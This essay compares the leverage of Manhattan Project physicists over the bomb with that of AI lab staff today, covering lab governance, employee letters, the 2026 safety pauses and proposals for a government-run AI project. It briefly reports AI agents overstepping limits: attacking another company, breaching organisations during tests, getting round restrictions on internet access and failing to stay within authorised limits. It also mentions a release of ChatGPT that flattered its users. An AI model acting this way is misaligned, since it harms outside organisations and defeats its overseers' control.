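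Inside a lab, even prominent researchers depend on managers for compute. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Two of the best-known researchers in the field led the team: Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

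Famous AI researchers could leave their lab and try to buy chips elsewhere, whereas a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 couldn't have raised money for even one rival plutonium plant. At the October price for an H100, the $3 billion that Sutskever's new company has raised would pay for about four training runs the size of Grok 3's, if he could find enough chips and spent the money on nothing else. Anthropic spends that much on training, research and internal use in about three months. Researchers who leave must therefore persuade investors to pay for the compute, and investors who put up billions of dollars will usually want a product in return.

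## Who decides, and how much say do the experts have?

An AI lab has investors and customers to satisfy, whereas the bomb project had one backer, the US government, which wanted a weapon.

### Orders from the White House

On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt. According to the Atomic Archive, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to come back for permission before producing anything. A Top Policy Group handled broad policy. Its members were the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush, and Bush's deputy, James Conant. The Department of Energy points out that Roosevelt approved the project in steps rather than in a single decision. By the time he gave his final approval in December 1942, it was almost inevitable.

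Scientists had plenty of say over methods. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* names the seven men who directed the work after a reorganisation in late 1941, all of them scientists or engineers. The Army took over the next year but left the design of the bomb to Oppenheimer's laboratory.

Contractors also had a say in technical decisions. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because its directors didn't want it called a war profiteer. The physicists' design had 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers insisted on about 500 more as a safety margin, which some physicists thought wasteful. When reactor poisoning shut the first reactor down in 1944, the operators used the spare channels to add enough fuel to keep it running. The extra channels may have saved the plutonium programme months, but DuPont had no say in what the Army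 did with the plutonium.

### Keeping the scientists out of policy

British scientists had advised their government on how to use the bomb. When Bush mentioned this, Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not do the same. Ord says Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy, partly to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Ord thinks excluding the scientists from policy was a large mistake, because several had thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had. He would have asked them for written, explicitly non-binding advice.

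Bush was strict partly because, as Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) explains, he received a flood of proposals that were all supposedly vital to the war. He also believed his organisation would stop working if people could bypass its chain of command. When Lawrence pressed him in 1941 to speed up the work on fission, Bush told him he could either complain through the internal procedure or be "utterly on the outside".

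Bush had got his own position by bypassing the established channels. In 1940 he won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, and then got the president's approval for a new research agency in under ten minutes. Critics called this a grab for authority and money by a small group of scientists and engineers, and Bush later admitted they were right.

### Bohr's appeal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr got closer to changing policy than any other scientist. In 1944 he wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race.

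Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis put the Churchill meeting first, in a study of the scientists' failures that Langosco (2022) quotes at length in *Linkpost*. The accounts differ partly because Bohr first reached Roosevelt through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter. Bohr saw Churchill in May and met Roosevelt in person only in August.

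Churchill rejected Bohr's idea outright. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him, but the next month he and Churchill secretly agreed to tell the Soviets nothing and to put Bohr under surveillance. Roosevelt could easily be friendly to Bohr, but acting on his advice would have meant quarrelling with his main ally in the middle of a war. Ord thinks there was little to lose by telling the Soviets, since their spies already had the secrets, but neither leader knew that. It is also unclear whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War.

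### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton told the Chicago laboratory the next day, and seven scientists there, led by James Franck, wrote a reply.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that other countries would not trust the United States to help abolish a weapon it had just used in a surprise attack. It also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible to extend its lead, because an arms race would start the morning after the bomb became public.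 The report expected other nations to need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The report from Franck's group came ten days after the committee had decided. On 16 June the committee's four scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed with Franck's group. In their *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

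The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He accepted his experts' advice on using the bomb, which matched what his officials had already decided, and mostly ignored the rest.

### Szilard's petition

In the spring of 1945, Szilard tried to reach the president directly with a memorandum, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. Old associates of Truman in Kansas City then helped Szilard get a White House appointment, and Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, the next secretary of state. Palladium reports that Byrnes disliked Szilard and his wish to help make policy. According to Ord, Byrnes also argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

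In early July, Szilard (1945) wrote *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He then weakened it to attract more support. In the final version, *Petition from Leo Szilard and Other Scientists to President Harry S Truman*, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They dated it 17 July, the day after the Trinity test.

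General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which meant through him. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Compton to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Ord says the petition went through Byrnes, but he may be confusing it with the memorandum that Byrnes had refused to pass on in the spring.

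Few people could have signed the petition, because Groves told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs and many didn't know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the authorities stopped it from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to pass it round, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of agreeing.

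Even the Chicago scientists disagreed about what to do with the bomb. On 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of them. Forty-six per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan before any full use, 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15 per cent favoured whatever would be most effective militarily. An official who wanted to use the bomb could read "military demonstration" as support for doing so.

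Opposing the bomb's use carried some risk. Groves had long had Szilard watched and had considered imprisoning him. On 4 July he wrote to Churchill's science adviser, looking for evidence against Szilard. Ord says Groves fired many of those who signed the petition. The Nuclear Museum says only that few of them were able to continue in weapons work after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

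### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos as soon as he heard there was no German bomb to deter. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, security officers there suspected him of spying for the Soviets but let him go on condition that he told nobody why he was leaving. He was the only scientist to leave the wartime laboratory for moral reasons.

The laboratory could manage without one physicist. His resignation might have mattered more as an example to others, but his colleagues didn't know why he had left. Many would also have found it harder to leave than he did. Some of the younger technical staff were soldiers, who couldn't resign, and a young civilian who quit might have been drafted.

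While the Army still depended on the scientists for implosion, most of them feared a German bomb and did not want to withhold their work. By the time the Chicago group objected, the first bombs were nearly ready and the Army no longer needed the group's help.

### Expertise without office

Burja and Lerangis conclude that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". They think prestige, access, expertise and good arguments aren't enough, because officials can still ignore you. In his Palladium essay, Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Bush, who understood Washington, had the right connections and led people used to working in a hierarchy. But Bush got his authority partly by leaving policy to generals and politicians, so his success doesn't show that Szilard could have won the argument over Japan by being better at politics.

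Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. A commenter on his post objects that Bohr and Szilard may have failed because their goals were so hard to achieve. The commenter suggests that scientists do better when their advice fits what governments already want, and gives the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a possible example.

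The bomb's history mostly supports the commenter. Szilard and Mark Oliphant held no American office when they urged the government to take the bomb seriously. They had some success because they were offering a weapon to a government worried about Germany. After the war, Szilard campaigned against military control of atomic energy, and Congress put civilians in charge in 1946.

An official position didn't guarantee influence either. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, which recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

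### Who runs an AI lab?

The claim in War on the Rocks that AI executives answer to investors and shareholders is only partly true. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't overrule him. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of its directors. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted these structures to let directors put safety ahead of profit, but none of the three companies' arrangements gives researchers a vote.

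Customers have influence too. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. Some expert testers had said beforehand that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked it. The company withdrew it within days and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call. That August OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, and users complained so much that it brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days.

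The bomb project also had deadlines, and its leaders hurried to test the plutonium bomb before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. But an AI company faces a new deadline every few months, often because of a competitor. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. A researcher who loses an argument for more testing time can try again at the next release, whereas Franck's group had only one chance.

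AI staff can also limit how people use their product. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they can advise releasing a model to a few customers first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5 so that trusted users could fix security weaknesses. Physicists could not build a similar limit into a bomb to stop it from exploding over a city. Managers can still loosen the limits on AI models, and a company that has released a product to millions of people has little control over how they use what the limits allow.

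AI companies also have many aims, which makes it easier for them to give way on one. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Maven was a tiny part of Google's business, and the Pentagon continued it with other contractors. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

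### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By late on 21 November Altman had agreed to return, and most of the board was leaving.

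This is a problem for the strong version of Burja and Lerangis's claim. The directors had the legal power to decide and included an eminent expert, but they lost to people with no formal say. About nine in ten employees had signed, whereas Szilard got 70 signatures at one laboratory in a project that employed more than 100,000 people.

The episode doesn't show that staff could stop a lab from building something dangerous. Microsoft was offering them the same work, so they could threaten to leave without giving it up. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development.

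Employees who want to slow AI down are in a weaker position. A rich company probably won't offer to hire them all to develop AI more slowly, and their own shares may lose value if they succeed.

### Resignations and letters

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained about compute and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, where he could continue much the same research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI shortly before, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and said it would not take back shares staff had already earned.

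More recently, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his shares vested. Rotblat's employers let him leave only if he kept quiet, whereas Coxon could explain his decision to the press. But War on the Rocks notes that company leaders still decide which models to release, despite public resignations and calls for regulation from AI staff.

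The largest joint effort so far is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,100 employees had signed by its launch in July 2026. That is nearly 16 times the number who signed Szilard's petition, which had to go through a general, whereas the employees could publish their letter themselves. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many would stop work. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The similar title suggests that he had noticed the letter, but he had his own reasons for worrying about the speed of AI development and had already called for government intervention in June.

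### The pauses of 2026

Later that summer, AI companies began to stop some of their own work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) and Axios (August 2026) describe OpenAI's first pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported a second pause at OpenAI. Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

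| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | In July its AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and some riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
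| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | On 20 September an agent got round limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

News agencies disagree about the cause of OpenAI's second pause. The Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Either way, every entry in the table follows an incident or a failed test.

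The companies paused only after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, and these incidents best explain the timing. AI researchers had been resigning and signing letters about safety since at least 2023 without bringing about such pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic even weakened its promise to pause. According to Semafor (February 2026), it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

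Staff may still have influenced how the companies responded. The letter came out in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered. OpenAI could have fixed the faulty test environment and carried on training, but managers who had just seen so many signatures may have been less willing to do so. Employees also run the tests and help write the rules on what counts as a failure. If those tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers who designed them may have had more effect than the letter did.

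The law probably played a smaller part. No American law required a company to pause. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's rules call for safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, and in August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. Ignoring its rules would have broken the law, but a $1 million fine is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Lawsuits and pressure from officials may have worried it more.

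Concern for its reputation gave OpenAI reasons both to pause and to keep going. In late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion. Another break-in might have put investors off, but they also wanted OpenAI to have new products to sell. The August pauses were a compromise that put little of its lead at risk, since rivals have usually needed three or four months to catch up with a leading OpenAI model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Its second pause could set it back much further, because OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

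### Do AI researchers have more leverage than the physicists had?

AI researchers can leave for a competitor, explain why in public, and organise across companies in a way Groves would never have allowed. Their employers also continue to need them, because each model is followed by another. On this reading, they have more leverage than the physicists, whose employer could do without most of them once the bomb was ready.

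But companies also have less freedom to give their staff what they want. Truman could have decided not to use the bomb without worrying that another country would drop one the next month. An AI company that stops for a year may lose its customers, investors and remaining staff to competitors that carry on. In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Altman said he agreed. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

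AI staff seem to have more leverage over their employer than the physicists had over theirs, but less over the technology as a whole. They have won changes to contracts, got a chief executive reinstated, and persuaded Google to give up a small military project. None of these changes put their employer far behind its rivals, as a long pause would, and so far no company's staff have won a long pause.

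The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" would have a better chance if they acted together. Suppose half of the 1,100 were among the 2,000 to 3,000 people estimated earlier to have helped train a frontier model. If those 550 all stopped work, the labs would lose between 18 and 28 per cent of the industry's most experienced people, and couldn't replace them all by hiring from each other.

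## Would a government-run AI project make the comparison fit?

AI researchers can choose between rival employers, and those employers can buy compute, partly because governments have left AI development to companies. A government could instead combine the leading labs' staff and compute in one programme that it directs, known as a centralised AI project. AI development would then look more like the Manhattan Project, and some of the conditions that gave the physicists influence might return.

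### The case for one project

In November 2024, the US-China Commission put a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme first among its 32 recommendations to Congress, MeriTalk reported. That June, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that was a good idea.

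Aschenbrenner thinks AI much smarter than people will determine the military balance, and he doubts that any government would leave such a weapon to a chief executive. He also thinks that companies need help from American intelligence agencies to stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, and that this problem alone requires a government project. He adds that competing labs can't easily slow down to fix a safety problem, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to be careful.

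Others share his worry about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly got into every American frontier lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced states without government help. But the government could help companies guard their data centres without taking over their research.

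The project Aschenbrenner expects is closer to a defence contract with Boeing than to an Army laboratory. He thinks the labs will merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A core team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure site and face strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. So he assumes that a small group of experts would do the central work, but he doesn't assume that they would be in charge.

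His precedent is the bomb, which the government pursued because of a secret British report and the urging of a few insiders. It did not wait until most scientists believed a bomb was possible, as he says it did. A government might therefore take over AI without waiting for researchers to agree, or ignore them when they do.

### Is a takeover inevitable?

Armies depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, yet the US government buys all of these from private companies. It keeps secret only the last steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, the military can buy a model and keep its own data and applications secret. The atomic bomb was different because enriched uranium had almost no other use during the war.

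The comparison with electricity has a weakness, though, because stolen weights are ready to use, while someone who steals the plans for a power station still has to build it. The more a single model can do without further work, the stronger the government's reason to control it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast could help to fulfil itself, because officials who believe a race is inevitable may start one. The Allies' mistaken belief that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb shows how that can happen.

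Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a large public programme modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. It would be civilian and open, and would fund education, energy, safety research and alternatives to the Transformer. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI has spread irreversibly since 2017, so trying to restrict it would mainly hold back Americans. They also doubt that the United States would beat China at building infrastructure, as China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

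Their programme would make AI less like the bomb, since researchers would keep publishing and companies would keep competing. Apollo is an odd model for it in one respect, because a Moon landing is a much clearer goal than AGI.

### How much compute could a project pool?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated how big a training run an American project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private compute, and spend as large a share of GDP, roughly, as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They also assumed political support and ample money, and did not predict that such a project would happen.

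At Apollo's peak, NASA received about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, which would be $244 billion a year in 2025. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that rate, with a fifth going on things other than hardware. A dollar spent on H100 chips bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they expected that to improve by 30 per cent a year. The training run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips would achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Less precise arithmetic would then double the total:

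0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales. On that trend, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they said could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. I get 1.9 × 10²⁹ using the same 40 per cent and doubling as in the first estimate. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the compute of Grok 3 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

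The second method assumes no extra spending, because companies were already on course to buy that many chips. Much of what the government would contribute is therefore the pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would be worth roughly one year. At that rate, a run 500 times the size of Grok 3's would take:

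log(500) / log(4) ≈ 4.5 years

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so companies would reach the same point in mid-2029 without a government project. A project that finished by the end of 2027 would save a little under two years.

### How the assumptions have held up

Raising the money has proved easy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about three times $244 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI or in the United States. But the cost of renting chips rose that year, and Berg and Ho had warned that they were ignoring the effect of extra demand on prices, so each dollar may buy less compute than they assumed.

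Power looks harder to secure. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, the largest in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly an eighth of the 7.4 gigawatts the project would need. Berg and Ho expected the government to find the rest by redirecting gas-fired power stations due to open in 2027, which may be possible, but only if the government decides to do it.

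Political support has been the weakest assumption. Berg and Ho's three years of spending would have started in 2025, but by December 2026 the government had not pooled the labs' chips. A project that began in 2027 could take over chips that companies had already bought, but it would have only months to connect and power them. It would also need intermediate runs to test which methods still work at larger sizes. The 2027 date now looks very unlikely, although pooling could still bring a large gain later.

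### Would more compute mean faster progress?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several ways that merging AI projects into one could slow the work. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. The paper does not quantify these effects and concludes that nobody can yet say whether a merger would speed up the United States.

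A simple calculation shows roughly how much a merger would have to slow research to cancel the benefit of pooling. Suppose better methods make training ten times more efficient each year, which is Ho's best guess, and a merger cuts this to five times. The project would fall behind by a factor of two every year, so it would lose a fourfold or fivefold advantage from pooling in a little over two years. The slower rate is invented, and a merger could also speed up research by letting every team see the others' results. Still, pooling is a one-off gain, while bad management would slow the project every year.

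Competition also limits the damage from bad management, because researchers and customers can leave a badly run lab for a better one. If the only project is badly run, its managers can carry on for years without anyone knowing how much faster a rival would have been. The Manhattan Project seems to have avoided this problem under Groves, but a government can't count on finding a manager as capable.

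Forethought tentatively thinks that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. Forethought also considers whether a bigger lead over China would let the United States slow down when AI became dangerous. That might work, but leaders who had justified the project as a race would find it hard to stop, just as the US Army kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out of the race.

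### What Washington has done so far

In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, repeated the comparison the following September. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, thinks the order undermines the comparison because it directs the energy secretary to secure access to proprietary data and look for resources that companies could supply. Zhang sees the government as just another customer for technology it doesn't own or control.

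That is mostly right, but two of Zhang's points are weaker. He calls the mission an unfunded mandate, noting that the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order. American presidents routinely put such wording in their orders because only Congress can provide money. Zhang also says that the wartime government hired the scientists, but the University of California employed the staff at Los Alamos under a contract. The bomb project used contractors, as the Genesis Mission does, but it differed in that the Army decided what its contractors would make and owned the result.

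The government has also tried to dictate the terms on which it uses a model. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked these measures, but the litigation continued.

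The company could refuse because it had many other customers. The department could do without Claude because other labs sold similar models, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. In 1944, Los Alamos had only one customer and the Army had only one bomb laboratory, so neither had that freedom.

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), one proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund, while Anthropic was not taking part. Owning shares wouldn't necessarily give the government control. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, distinguishes non-voting shares, which would give citizens part of the profits, from "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. Even with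 a veto, officials could only block a company's decisions, not choose what its researchers worked on.

At the White House on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer.

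The new Super Intelligence Force is less of a central project than it sounds. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as an AI research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and will recommend better responses to incidents under existing powers. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

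By December the companies were asking the government to take more control than it wanted. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei suggested officials should be able to block training runs and releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, replied that start-ups, unlike big labs, couldn't afford such rules. No new laws had been passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

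Aschenbrenner expected alarm among scientists and executives, together with a frightening event such as AI hacking critical systems, to lead to a government-run AI project. AI agents have since broken into other companies' systems, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think their best internal models are no longer safe to release, yet the government has responded with a voluntary accord and task forces. That response counts against his forecast, but he could still be right, because he also said the government would act late and then very suddenly, as it did over Covid, and his deadline is 2028.

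For now, AI development in the United States is much closer to private control than to a government takeover. The government buys AI and pressures and investigates companies, but it doesn't direct any lab's research.

If officials wanted more, they might not need to nationalise anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. A president could try to reserve so much compute for one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

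### What would a takeover change?

The table shows what would happen to the six differences if the US government merged the American labs, stopped selling their models and classified their new research.

| Difference | Effect of a takeover | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Many competitors | Removed within the United States | Chinese and other foreign labs |
| Commercial goals | Removed | Disagreements between officials |
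| Open publication | Reduced | Published methods, downloaded models, foreign research |
| Compute for sale | Reduced | Chips abroad and chips too few for a frontier run |
| Large talent pool | Mostly unchanged | Researchers abroad and people the project didn't hire |
| Open-ended problem | Unchanged | No agreed test for AGI |

The government project Aschenbrenner expects would change less. If the companies stayed on as partners, they would still have shareholders and would want to sell what they learned.

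Merging the labs would reduce researchers' bargaining power as individuals but increase it as a group. An American researcher who quit could no longer keep working at the frontier without going abroad, so a threat to leave would carry less weight. But if the whole staff refused to work, no other American lab could continue the work. The wartime physicists were in much the same position. Today's researchers would still have less power over the technology than the physicists did, because Chinese labs have been only about seven months behind on average.

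Whether researchers could use that strength would depend partly on how the government designed the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause and giving anonymous dissenters a representative to argue for them. She also wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block new training runs. Neither the scientists who signed Szilard's petition nor Oppenheimer's committee on the hydrogen bomb had any such power. But leaders in a hurry may not want to give experts a binding vote and could copy the wartime rules instead.

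Secrecy would protect new ideas better than old ones, because the government can't withdraw what people have already published. The government could take over American data centres, but not the chips in other countries. A foreign lab would have to do more for itself than it does today, but it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

A government takeover could unintentionally make talent scarcer. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees, including some from enemy countries. American security clearances now normally require citizenship, and many researchers at American labs are foreign. If the project excluded these researchers, its remaining staff would be harder to replace, and some of those excluded might join foreign rivals.

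Researchers still wouldn't know what is missing from AGI if a government took over the work. Officials could choose a narrower goal with a clear test of success, such as a model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. Even then, experts wouldn't have the influence over the schedule that the implosion specialists had unless the goal turned out to depend on work that very few of them could do.
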